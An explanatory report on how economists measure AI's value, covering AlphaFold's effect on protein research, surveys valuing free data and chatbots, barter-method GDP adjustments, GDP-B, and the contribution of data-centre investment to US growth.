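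Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than the structural biology baseline, a larger difference than for researchers who built on the other advances. They published only 2.5% more papers. They and their papers were 23% to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent, but the increase was similar for the other advances, so it may come from working on something new rather than from using AI.

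Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but clinical citations did not increase significantly for the researchers who wrote them or for their laboratories. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that clinical citations may be too few or too concentrated to show an effect. Another possibility is that scientists cited AlphaFold mainly in papers that would have interested clinicians anyway.

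Citations are a loose measure of AlphaFold's use. About 41,000 papers cite it directly, roughly 28,000 of them for their methods. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 200,000 papers use elements of AlphaFold in their methods, though most of those papers are linked to it only through other papers. The company also describes the rise of over 40% as a rise in "novel" experimental structures, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson measured that rise for experimental structures in general and assessed novelty separately. They found that AlphaFold's users tended to work on less familiar proteins, but warn that they can't establish cause and effect.

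Two independent studies from 2026 give different pictures.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold and other structural biologists | +45% to +49% |
| Hill and Stein | All structures before and after July 2021 | Almost none |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well and those it predicts poorly | +41% |

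Mohnen and Gans measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, for 530,495 proteins. After AlphaFold's release, experiments on proteins it predicted entirely with high confidence rose by 41% relative to those with no high-confidence predictions. But the extra work went into proteins that scientists had already studied. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins didn't increase, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common.

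A relative rise of 41% can occur without any rise in the total. Suppose scientists solve 100 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones. If they switch to 117 and 83, the first group has grown by 41% relative to the second, but the total is still 200. AlphaFold also may not have caused all of the gain among its users, if the people who adopted it were already about to solve more structures.

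The findings on the direction of research are harder to reconcile. If experimenters had moved strongly towards well-predicted proteins, the average confidence score of the proteins they solved should have risen, but Hill and Stein find that it fell by about one point, a tiny change. They also cite Qian, who found that within narrow classes of protein, experimenters moved away from the best-predicted ones. Mohnen and Gans's warning that AlphaFold may narrow the search is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is correct.

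There is better evidence that AlphaFold changed how people do experiments. X-ray data alone don't give a protein's full structure, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. They often couldn't do this when no similar protein had been solved, but now they can start from an AlphaFold prediction. By the end of Hill and Stein's data, researchers had started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures they solved this way when no closely related protein had been solved experimentally, compared with about 10% when one had. The benefit is an easier experiment, which a count of structures doesn't measure.

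Hill and Stein also looked at research beyond protein structures, such as what proteins do in cells and how they affect disease. They used difference-in-differences to compare proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with those that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others. By 2024, these papers were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the idea that it caused the shift. But the 16% to 25% rise is also a relative figure, so scientists may have changed topics without doing more research overall.

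They found no such shift in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. Something other than missing structures may also have limited drug research on these proteins. Before testing drugs, researchers need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, and AlphaFold doesn't predict either.

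In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or research in a paper that had seemed to show AI speeding up the whole path from discovery to product. The paper, by MIT PhD student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, dated from November 2024 and described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams using the tool created 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. These percentages are useless even as a rough guide, and any forecast that relied on them needs other evidence. The bad data also don't show that AI fails to help in materials laboratories.

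### Asking users what free data is worth

*Data-driven discovery* (Beagrie and Houghton, 2021) valued 44 of EMBL-EBI's free data resources as part of the institute's programme to demonstrate its economic value. Its survey received 4,920 usable responses in March 2021, four months before the AlphaFold database opened, so the figures don't include that database. Running the 44 resources cost about £110 million a year, including a rough allowance for partners' spending.

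| Method | What it measures | Annual value | Multiple of running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access value | Time that users spend finding and obtaining data | £465 million | 4 |
| Use value | Time that users spend working with the data | £5.5 billion | 49 |
| Willingness to pay | The most that users would pay for access | £1.25 billion | 11 |
| Willingness to accept | The least that users would take to go without | £68,600 per respondent | Not calculated |
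| Efficiency | Time that the data saves users | £2.6–11 billion | 23–102 |

Access value and use value measure users' costs. Users spent more than 140 million hours a year working with the data, and Beagrie and Houghton value an hour at about £38. Someone who spends £12,000 worth of time on the data presumably gets at least that much benefit, but the net gain after subtracting the value of their time could be small or enormous. If AI halved the hours needed for the same work, the use value would also halve. Beagrie and Houghton reply that people use a resource more when it gets easier to use. That is probably true, but the extra use might not make up for all the hours saved.

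The problem is worse for something as quick as looking up a protein. The typical respondent took five minutes, worth about £3, to obtain the last data they had used. If an AlphaFold structure takes as long to find, its access value is about £3, compared with a replacement cost of $100,000.

The efficiency estimate is closer to what most people mean by a benefit, but it relies on users' guesses. Respondents said on average that the data made their research 53% more efficient, excluding 27 people who reported a negative effect. It isn't clear what they meant. For every 100 hours they work, the data saves 53 hours if they meant that they get 53% more done in the same time. If they meant that the work takes 53% less time, it would have taken 213 hours without the data, so the saving is 113 hours. The range from £2.6 billion to £11 billion comes from a separate uncertainty about whether the gain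 applies only to the time users spend with EMBL-EBI's data or to all their working time.

All the totals also depend on the number of users, which nobody knows. EMBL-EBI's records show visits from 41 million internet addresses in 2020, but one person can have many addresses. Beagrie and Houghton divided by 80, a ratio from a 2010 analysis of web traffic, and made smaller adjustments for things like working from home. This gave 450,000 to 500,000 users. If the right ratio were 40, the number of users and every total in the table would double. The survey's respondents may also value the data more than other users do, since they chose to fill in a long questionnaire.

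Willingness to pay, divided among all the estimated users, comes to between £2,500 and £2,800 each, about 4% of the £68,600 that respondents wanted for going without AlphaFold. One reason for the gap is that people's budgets limit what they can offer but not what they can ask for. £68,600 is also about a year's full-time pay at £38 an hour, so some respondents may have been putting a price on their jobs.

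That isn't absurd, given that about a third of respondents said losing access would have a severe impact on their work. Of those who answered both questions, 58% said they could neither have obtained the last data they used from another source nor produced it themselves. But many researchers who lost a database would eventually move to other useful work, so the lasting loss to science would probably be much less than £68,600 a year per researcher.

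## Free AI in GDP and in measures of consumer benefit

In 2026, economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put a price on going without AI chatbots, much as the survey of EMBL-EBI's users did for free data. They estimated that Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from chatbots. Three other economists, two of them at the agency that compiles US GDP, instead valued free AI at what it costs to provide. They estimated that counting it along with older free content such as television and websites would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to US growth between 2022 and 2025.

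Both groups were trying to value the AI use that people don't pay for. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan and 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% of users weren't paying for that plan. But both methods value people's access to AI and leave out what volunteers make with it and give away.

### A month without chatbots

In March 2026, the Stanford economists asked Americans who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The results cover 1,908 people.

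The economists then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate what share of users would refuse any given offer. One way to write it is:

> Share who refuse an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^β)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β (beta) measures how quickly refusals fall as offers rise. The median was $11.48. Together with the published average, this implies a β of about 0.41, which gives the following shares.

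| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 17–18% |

The average willingness to accept is the area under this curve. At $100, for example, 29% of users would still refuse, so raising the offer from $100 to $101 adds about 29 cents to the average. Adding up every such step from zero to $500 gives $124.50 a month, and the total is:

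> $124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

The total counts only users aged 18 to 64, who are about 56% of Americans in that age group. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab repeated the survey and raised the total to $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

### An average eleven times the median

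Half of users would accept less than $12 to give up AI for a month, so most of the $124.50 average comes from a minority who value it much more. On the fitted curve, about 70% of the average comes from the part above $100.

The average is still the right figure for calculating a total. If nine people value something at $5 each and a tenth person values it at $955, it is worth $1,000 to the group, but multiplying the median by ten would give only $50. However, a total based on the average depends heavily on a few answers. About 270 people saw the $500 offer, and roughly 33 of them (12%) turned it down.

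The economists had to choose a maximum value for any one person, and they chose $500 because it was their highest offer. The choice matters because, on a curve with β below 1, the average keeps growing as the cap rises. The same curve gives these results with other caps:

| Most that any user's month can count for | Average | Total for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | About $65 | About $90 billion |
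| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | About $200 | About $280 billion |

The economists call the $500 cap conservative because some people would want more than that. But the curve seems too high near the top, where it puts the share of users refusing $500 at 17% or 18%, when only 12% refused. The two errors partly offset each other, and nobody knows which is larger.

The median better represents a typical user, but the paper is inconsistent about its growth. It gives the July 2025 figure as about $3.40 in some places and $2.27 in others, so by March 2026 the median had either more than tripled or risen fivefold. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was only $0.52. Avinash Collis, one of the economists, separately estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, using an average of $98 a month. If both the 2024 median and the average are right, half of users would have given up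 AI for about 50 cents when the average user wanted $98.

The growth in the total is also less certain than it looks. The economists report a rise of almost 50%, from $116 billion in July 2025. For that earlier total, they assumed that 48% of adults used AI, the share in February 2025. The same source gives 55% for August, which is much closer to the survey date. Using 55% would raise the 2025 total to about $133 billion and cut the growth to 29%.

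### What people say they would accept

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up or received the money offered. The economists acknowledge that people may answer differently when the choice is real. They argue that any such bias probably affected both surveys, so changes over time are more reliable than the totals. That is reasonable, but a stable bias would still make the $172 billion estimate too high or too low.

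The respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and may use AI more than most people do. Taking the number of users from another survey corrects the user count, but not the estimate of how much each user values AI.

About half of the respondents used AI for work. Someone who would struggle to keep up with colleagues without it might want a large payment to give it up because doing so could lower their salary, which is already counted in GDP. Adding the whole $172 billion to GDP would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

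Volunteers who program with AI probably value it more than the typical user does. The median value regular users placed on AI was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users, and people who used it for technical help, such as programming, also valued it more.

### Free AI as barter

Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as one side of an exchange. Television viewers get programmes and give advertisers their attention. Chatbot users get answers and give their attention or personal data to a company that hopes to sell them the paid version. The economists value what users receive at what it cost to produce, and leave out anything people pay for because GDP already includes it.

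Suppose a company spends $100 million on running a free chatbot. Households account for $60 million of the use and businesses for $40 million.

- **Households.** Their use is final consumption, like a trip to the cinema, so GDP rises by $60 million. To balance the books, statisticians would also record $60 million of income that households earned by supplying their attention.
- **Businesses.** Their use is an ingredient, like the flour in a baker's loaf. If a shop uses the chatbot to answer a customer in Spanish, the help is already part of the value of what the shop sells. Businesses receive $40 million of AI and supply $40 million of attention, so the extra input and the extra output cancel out and GDP doesn't change.

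Nakamura and colleagues had no direct data on how free AI use divides between home and work, so they applied the split for internet use in general. They took that split from surveys up to 2016 and extended it with other survey data and their own judgement. They warn that the adjustment to GDP is very sensitive to the split.

A volunteer who uses a free chatbot to fix an open-source software library counts as a household, so the method would add the cost of running the chatbot to GDP as consumer entertainment, like television.

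### Where the 0.22 percentage points come from

The 0.22 points cover all the free content that households use, not just AI. The same adjustment adds 0.09 points a year for 1995 to 2022 and 0.04 for 1929 to 1995. Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably explains the jump after 2022. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 0.22 points is roughly $66 billion of extra growth a year.

Most of free content's effect on real GDP growth comes from assumptions about prices. Over 2015 to 2025, free content adds 0.03 percentage points a year to growth in nominal GDP, which uses each year's own prices, but 0.15 points to growth in real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes. For example, if spending on free AI stays at $100 million while its price falls by 41%, statisticians record a 69% increase in the quantity of AI, because 1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69.

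Nakamura and colleagues calculate that the price of AI content fell by 41% a year from 2022 to 2025. Free AI answers have no market price, so they used two substitutes. One is the size of the datasets that companies use to train AI models, which has doubled every eight months. If doubling the data halves the price of a unit of AI software, that price falls by about 65% a year. The other is the price of cloud computing, which has been fairly stable. The geometric average of a 65% fall and no change is a fall of about 41%.

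But a model trained on twice as much data isn't necessarily twice as useful. If the datasets had doubled every sixteen months instead, the same calculation would show prices falling by about 23%, and $100 million of spending would buy 30% more AI rather than 69% more. The economists call their estimates preliminary and say they rest on strong assumptions about prices. The official GDP figures don't include the adjustment.

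### $407 billion of posts and videos

Nakamura and colleagues also estimate that Americans produced $407 billion worth of user-generated content in 2025. That means things amateurs post online without expecting payment, which seems to include volunteer software. The researchers keep this estimate separate from their adjustment to GDP because the national accounts exclude unpaid volunteers' work.

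The economists estimated the hours from a survey of what people do on their computers and phones. They multiplied each person's time online by the share of that person's activities that create content. If someone spends 20 hours a week online and reports eight activities, two of which create content, five hours count as content creation. This gave a total of 76 billion hours for 2016. They found no precise figures for later years, but other sources suggested that time on social media had levelled off.

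To value an hour of content creation, they started from a study of American colleges that got Facebook in 2004. Students with access were earning about 1% more a decade later. Applying that 1% to incomes nationwide gives $137 billion for 2014, or $2.10 per hour. For later years, they raised the $2.10 in line with the value of the content television viewers receive per hour of commercials watched.

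If people still spent 76 billion hours a year creating content in 2025, the $407 billion is about $5.40 an hour. Other hourly values would give very different totals. For 2016, the economists calculate $2.5 trillion if an amateur's hour is valued the same as a professional programmer's, $1.5 trillion if it is valued at the average wage, and $113 billion if it is valued only as much as an hour of someone watching commercials.

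Nakamura and colleagues describe activities ranging from "liking" a post to sharing an original video, but they don't mention writing software. They count any activity missing from the survey as zero, though some programming may be included by accident. If the person with 20 hours online spent 15 of them maintaining a free library, the method would still credit five hours to content, because it uses the number of activities and not the time spent on each. So the $407 billion isn't an estimate of what volunteer programmers produce, and nobody can derive one from it.

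The hourly value of $2.10 reflects what students may have gained in earnings from having Facebook, perhaps by finding jobs more easily. Even for posts and videos, it doesn't measure how much anyone enjoyed or learned from them.

### Whether to add consumer surplus to GDP

GDP-B, the broader measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed, adds people's benefits from new and free goods to ordinary GDP growth. The B stands for benefits. For a free good, the benefit is the extra spending that would leave someone just as well off without it:

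> Benefit = spending needed without the free good − spending needed with it

Someone who lives on $3,000 a month and would need $3,012 to be as well off without chatbots gets a benefit of $12 a month from them. If that benefit rises to $20 the next year, GDP-B grows by the extra $8 a month, even though the person's spending hasn't changed.

According to the Stanford figures, the surplus from AI grew by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026, equal to about 0.19% of a $30 trillion economy. Its closeness to the barter method's 0.22 points is a coincidence, because the Stanford figure is the change in what chatbots are worth to their users, while the barter method measures growth in the volume of all kinds of free content, valued at cost.

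The best argument for a measure like GDP-B is that GDP can fall when people become better off, as when a seller makes a program free. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to cause more such cases, for example in medical and legal services, and warn that statistics could then show a decline where users have gained. Coyle wrote in an earlier white paper, *Measuring AI* (2024), that about four-fifths of advanced economies can now be described as hard to measure.

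One argument against adding surplus to GDP is that surpluses from different products can't be added together the way sales can. Suppose a person uses both ChatGPT and Gemini. Losing either one would leave them only $2 a month worse off, since they could use the other, but losing both would leave them $12 worse off. Valuing the two products separately gives a total of $4, while valuing them together gives $12. Sales figures don't have this problem, because $20 spent on one product and $20 on another always make $40.

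Adding surplus for AI alone would also exaggerate AI's share of people's wellbeing, because the total would leave out the enormous surplus people get from things like tap water and antibiotics. If the total included everything, it would depend mostly on how the researchers capped people's answers, as the total for AI does.

Coyle and Poquiz describe two other ways to include free AI in the national accounts. Statisticians could record the cost of providing it, as Nakamura and colleagues do, or use the price of the paid version. At an assumed $20 a month, the second method would value 115 million users' access at about $28 billion a year. Applying one price to everyone probably overvalues access for people who have chosen not to pay $20 and undervalues it for those who would pay $200.

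It seems better to publish consumer surplus next to GDP than to add it to GDP. GDP would still be useful for tasks such as forecasting tax revenue, and readers could see how much of any gain came from survey answers. Collis has called for a dashboard of several measures instead of a single number. Official measures are likely to change slowly. Coyle called the changes in the 2025 System of National Accounts "very incremental" in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum*.

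### One fix under both methods

Suppose a volunteer spends ten hours using a free chatbot to fix a bug in a free software library, and a maintainer spends two hours reviewing the fix. Running the chatbot costs its provider $4. The volunteer would want to be paid $60 to go without AI for a month. The fix saves 1,000 people time worth $20 each. If the volunteer's and the maintainer's time is valued at $60 an hour, the two methods would give the following results.

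| | Value in the example | Barter method | Willingness to accept AI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the chatbot | $4 | $4 | Nothing |
| Volunteer's benefit from a month of AI | $60 | Nothing | $60 |
| Volunteer's ten hours | $600 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maintainer's two hours | $120 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Time saved for users | $20,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Neither the $4 nor the $60 would change if nobody had ever installed the library, or if the fix had broken it. If the volunteer had one of Anthropic's free plans for maintainers, the first entry would be larger, but it would still be the cost of providing the plan, not its list price of $1,200.

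The survey may capture some of the benefit to the library's users. A volunteer who cares about them might ask for more than $60, because losing AI would mean helping them less. But the volunteer is unlikely to know how many users there are or what the fix is worth to them. The separate estimate for user-generated content would add at most about $54 for the ten hours, if it counted them at all.

Economists can also apply the survey method to what volunteers produce. In slides on GDP-B, Brynjolfsson (2025) gives a median willingness to accept of $150 a year for Wikipedia, which volunteers write. That is slightly more than the median for AI chatbots in March 2026, which comes to about $138 over twelve months. The surveys differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the typical Wikipedia user values it about as much as the typical chatbot user values all chatbots together. To measure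 AI's contribution to Wikipedia, economists would also need to know how much worse Wikipedia would be without AI. The method still doesn't suit hidden libraries like jsdom.

The Stanford economists say their estimate leaves out externalities, including changes in people's expertise and in the rate of scientific discovery. These effects could be very large. If AI helps biologists find a treatment for a disease, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the biologists' answers about their own chatbots won't include it.

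Willingness to accept can rise even when people are no better off. Suppose a programmer gets $30 worth of help a month from a chatbot, and a public forum could provide $20 of it if the chatbot disappeared. The programmer would want $10 a month to give up the chatbot. If the forum then loses its visitors to chatbots, as Stack Overflow has, and could provide only $5 of the help, the programmer would want $25. The measured surplus from AI has risen by $15, but the programmer is getting the same help as before.

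### Data centres, pollution and lost evenings

AI affects GDP much more visibly through what companies spend to build it. When a company buys a data centre, statisticians count it in GDP as investment straight away, whatever people later use it for. Federal Reserve researchers Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimated this effect in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so they combined spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, some of which would have happened without AI.

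The Federal Reserve economists also had to subtract imports, because GDP covers only what a country produces itself. If an American company pays $100 for a foreign server and $20 to have it installed, investment rises by $120 but GDP by only $20. Axios' *AI's hidden boost* (2026) gives the economists' estimates for two recent quarters.

| Percentage points of annualised growth | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
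|---|---|---|
| AI-related spending before imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Contribution to GDP growth | 0.14 | 0.73 |

In the first quarter of 2026, the AI buildout accounted for about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth. This figure reflects what companies spent on producing AI but doesn't measure how much anyone gained from using it.

GDP also rises when households or governments pay to repair damage, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out for pollution and accidents. Suppose smoke from a power station that sells electricity to a data centre does $2 million of harm to the neighbours' health. If the neighbours spend $300,000 on medical treatment, statisticians count that spending in GDP as consumption but don't subtract the $2 million.

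Coyle and Poquiz list forecasts of US data centres' demand for electricity up to 2030, which range from growth of 7% a year (the International Energy Agency) to 18% a year (Barclays). At those rates, demand would rise by between 40% and 129% over five years. How much harm this does depends on how companies generate the power. The harm can also fall on people outside the country where the AI is used, and Coyle and Poquiz note that environmental accounts remain mostly national. A British survey of what chatbots are worth to their users would not count the pollution from an American data centre that serves them.

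To subtract the harm of air pollution from GDP, statisticians would need a value for clean air, which nobody buys. They would have to estimate it from things like medical costs or surveys, and would face many of the same difficulties as in valuing free software.

These measures also leave out the time volunteers lose. Someone who pays $20 for an AI tool and uses it to send a project ten worthless security reports adds $20 to household consumption. If each report takes 3.5 hours of the maintainers' time, as was assumed for curl, they lose 35 hours, and if they are unpaid, that loss doesn't change GDP. If the sender used a free chatbot, the barter method would count the cost of generating the reports as output, and the willingness-to-accept survey would count the amount the sender would want in return for giving up the chatbot. Coyle and Poquiz recommend making more use of time-use surveys,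 in which people record how they spend their day. Such a survey could at least show the 35 hours if it had a category for reviewing AI-generated material sent by other people.
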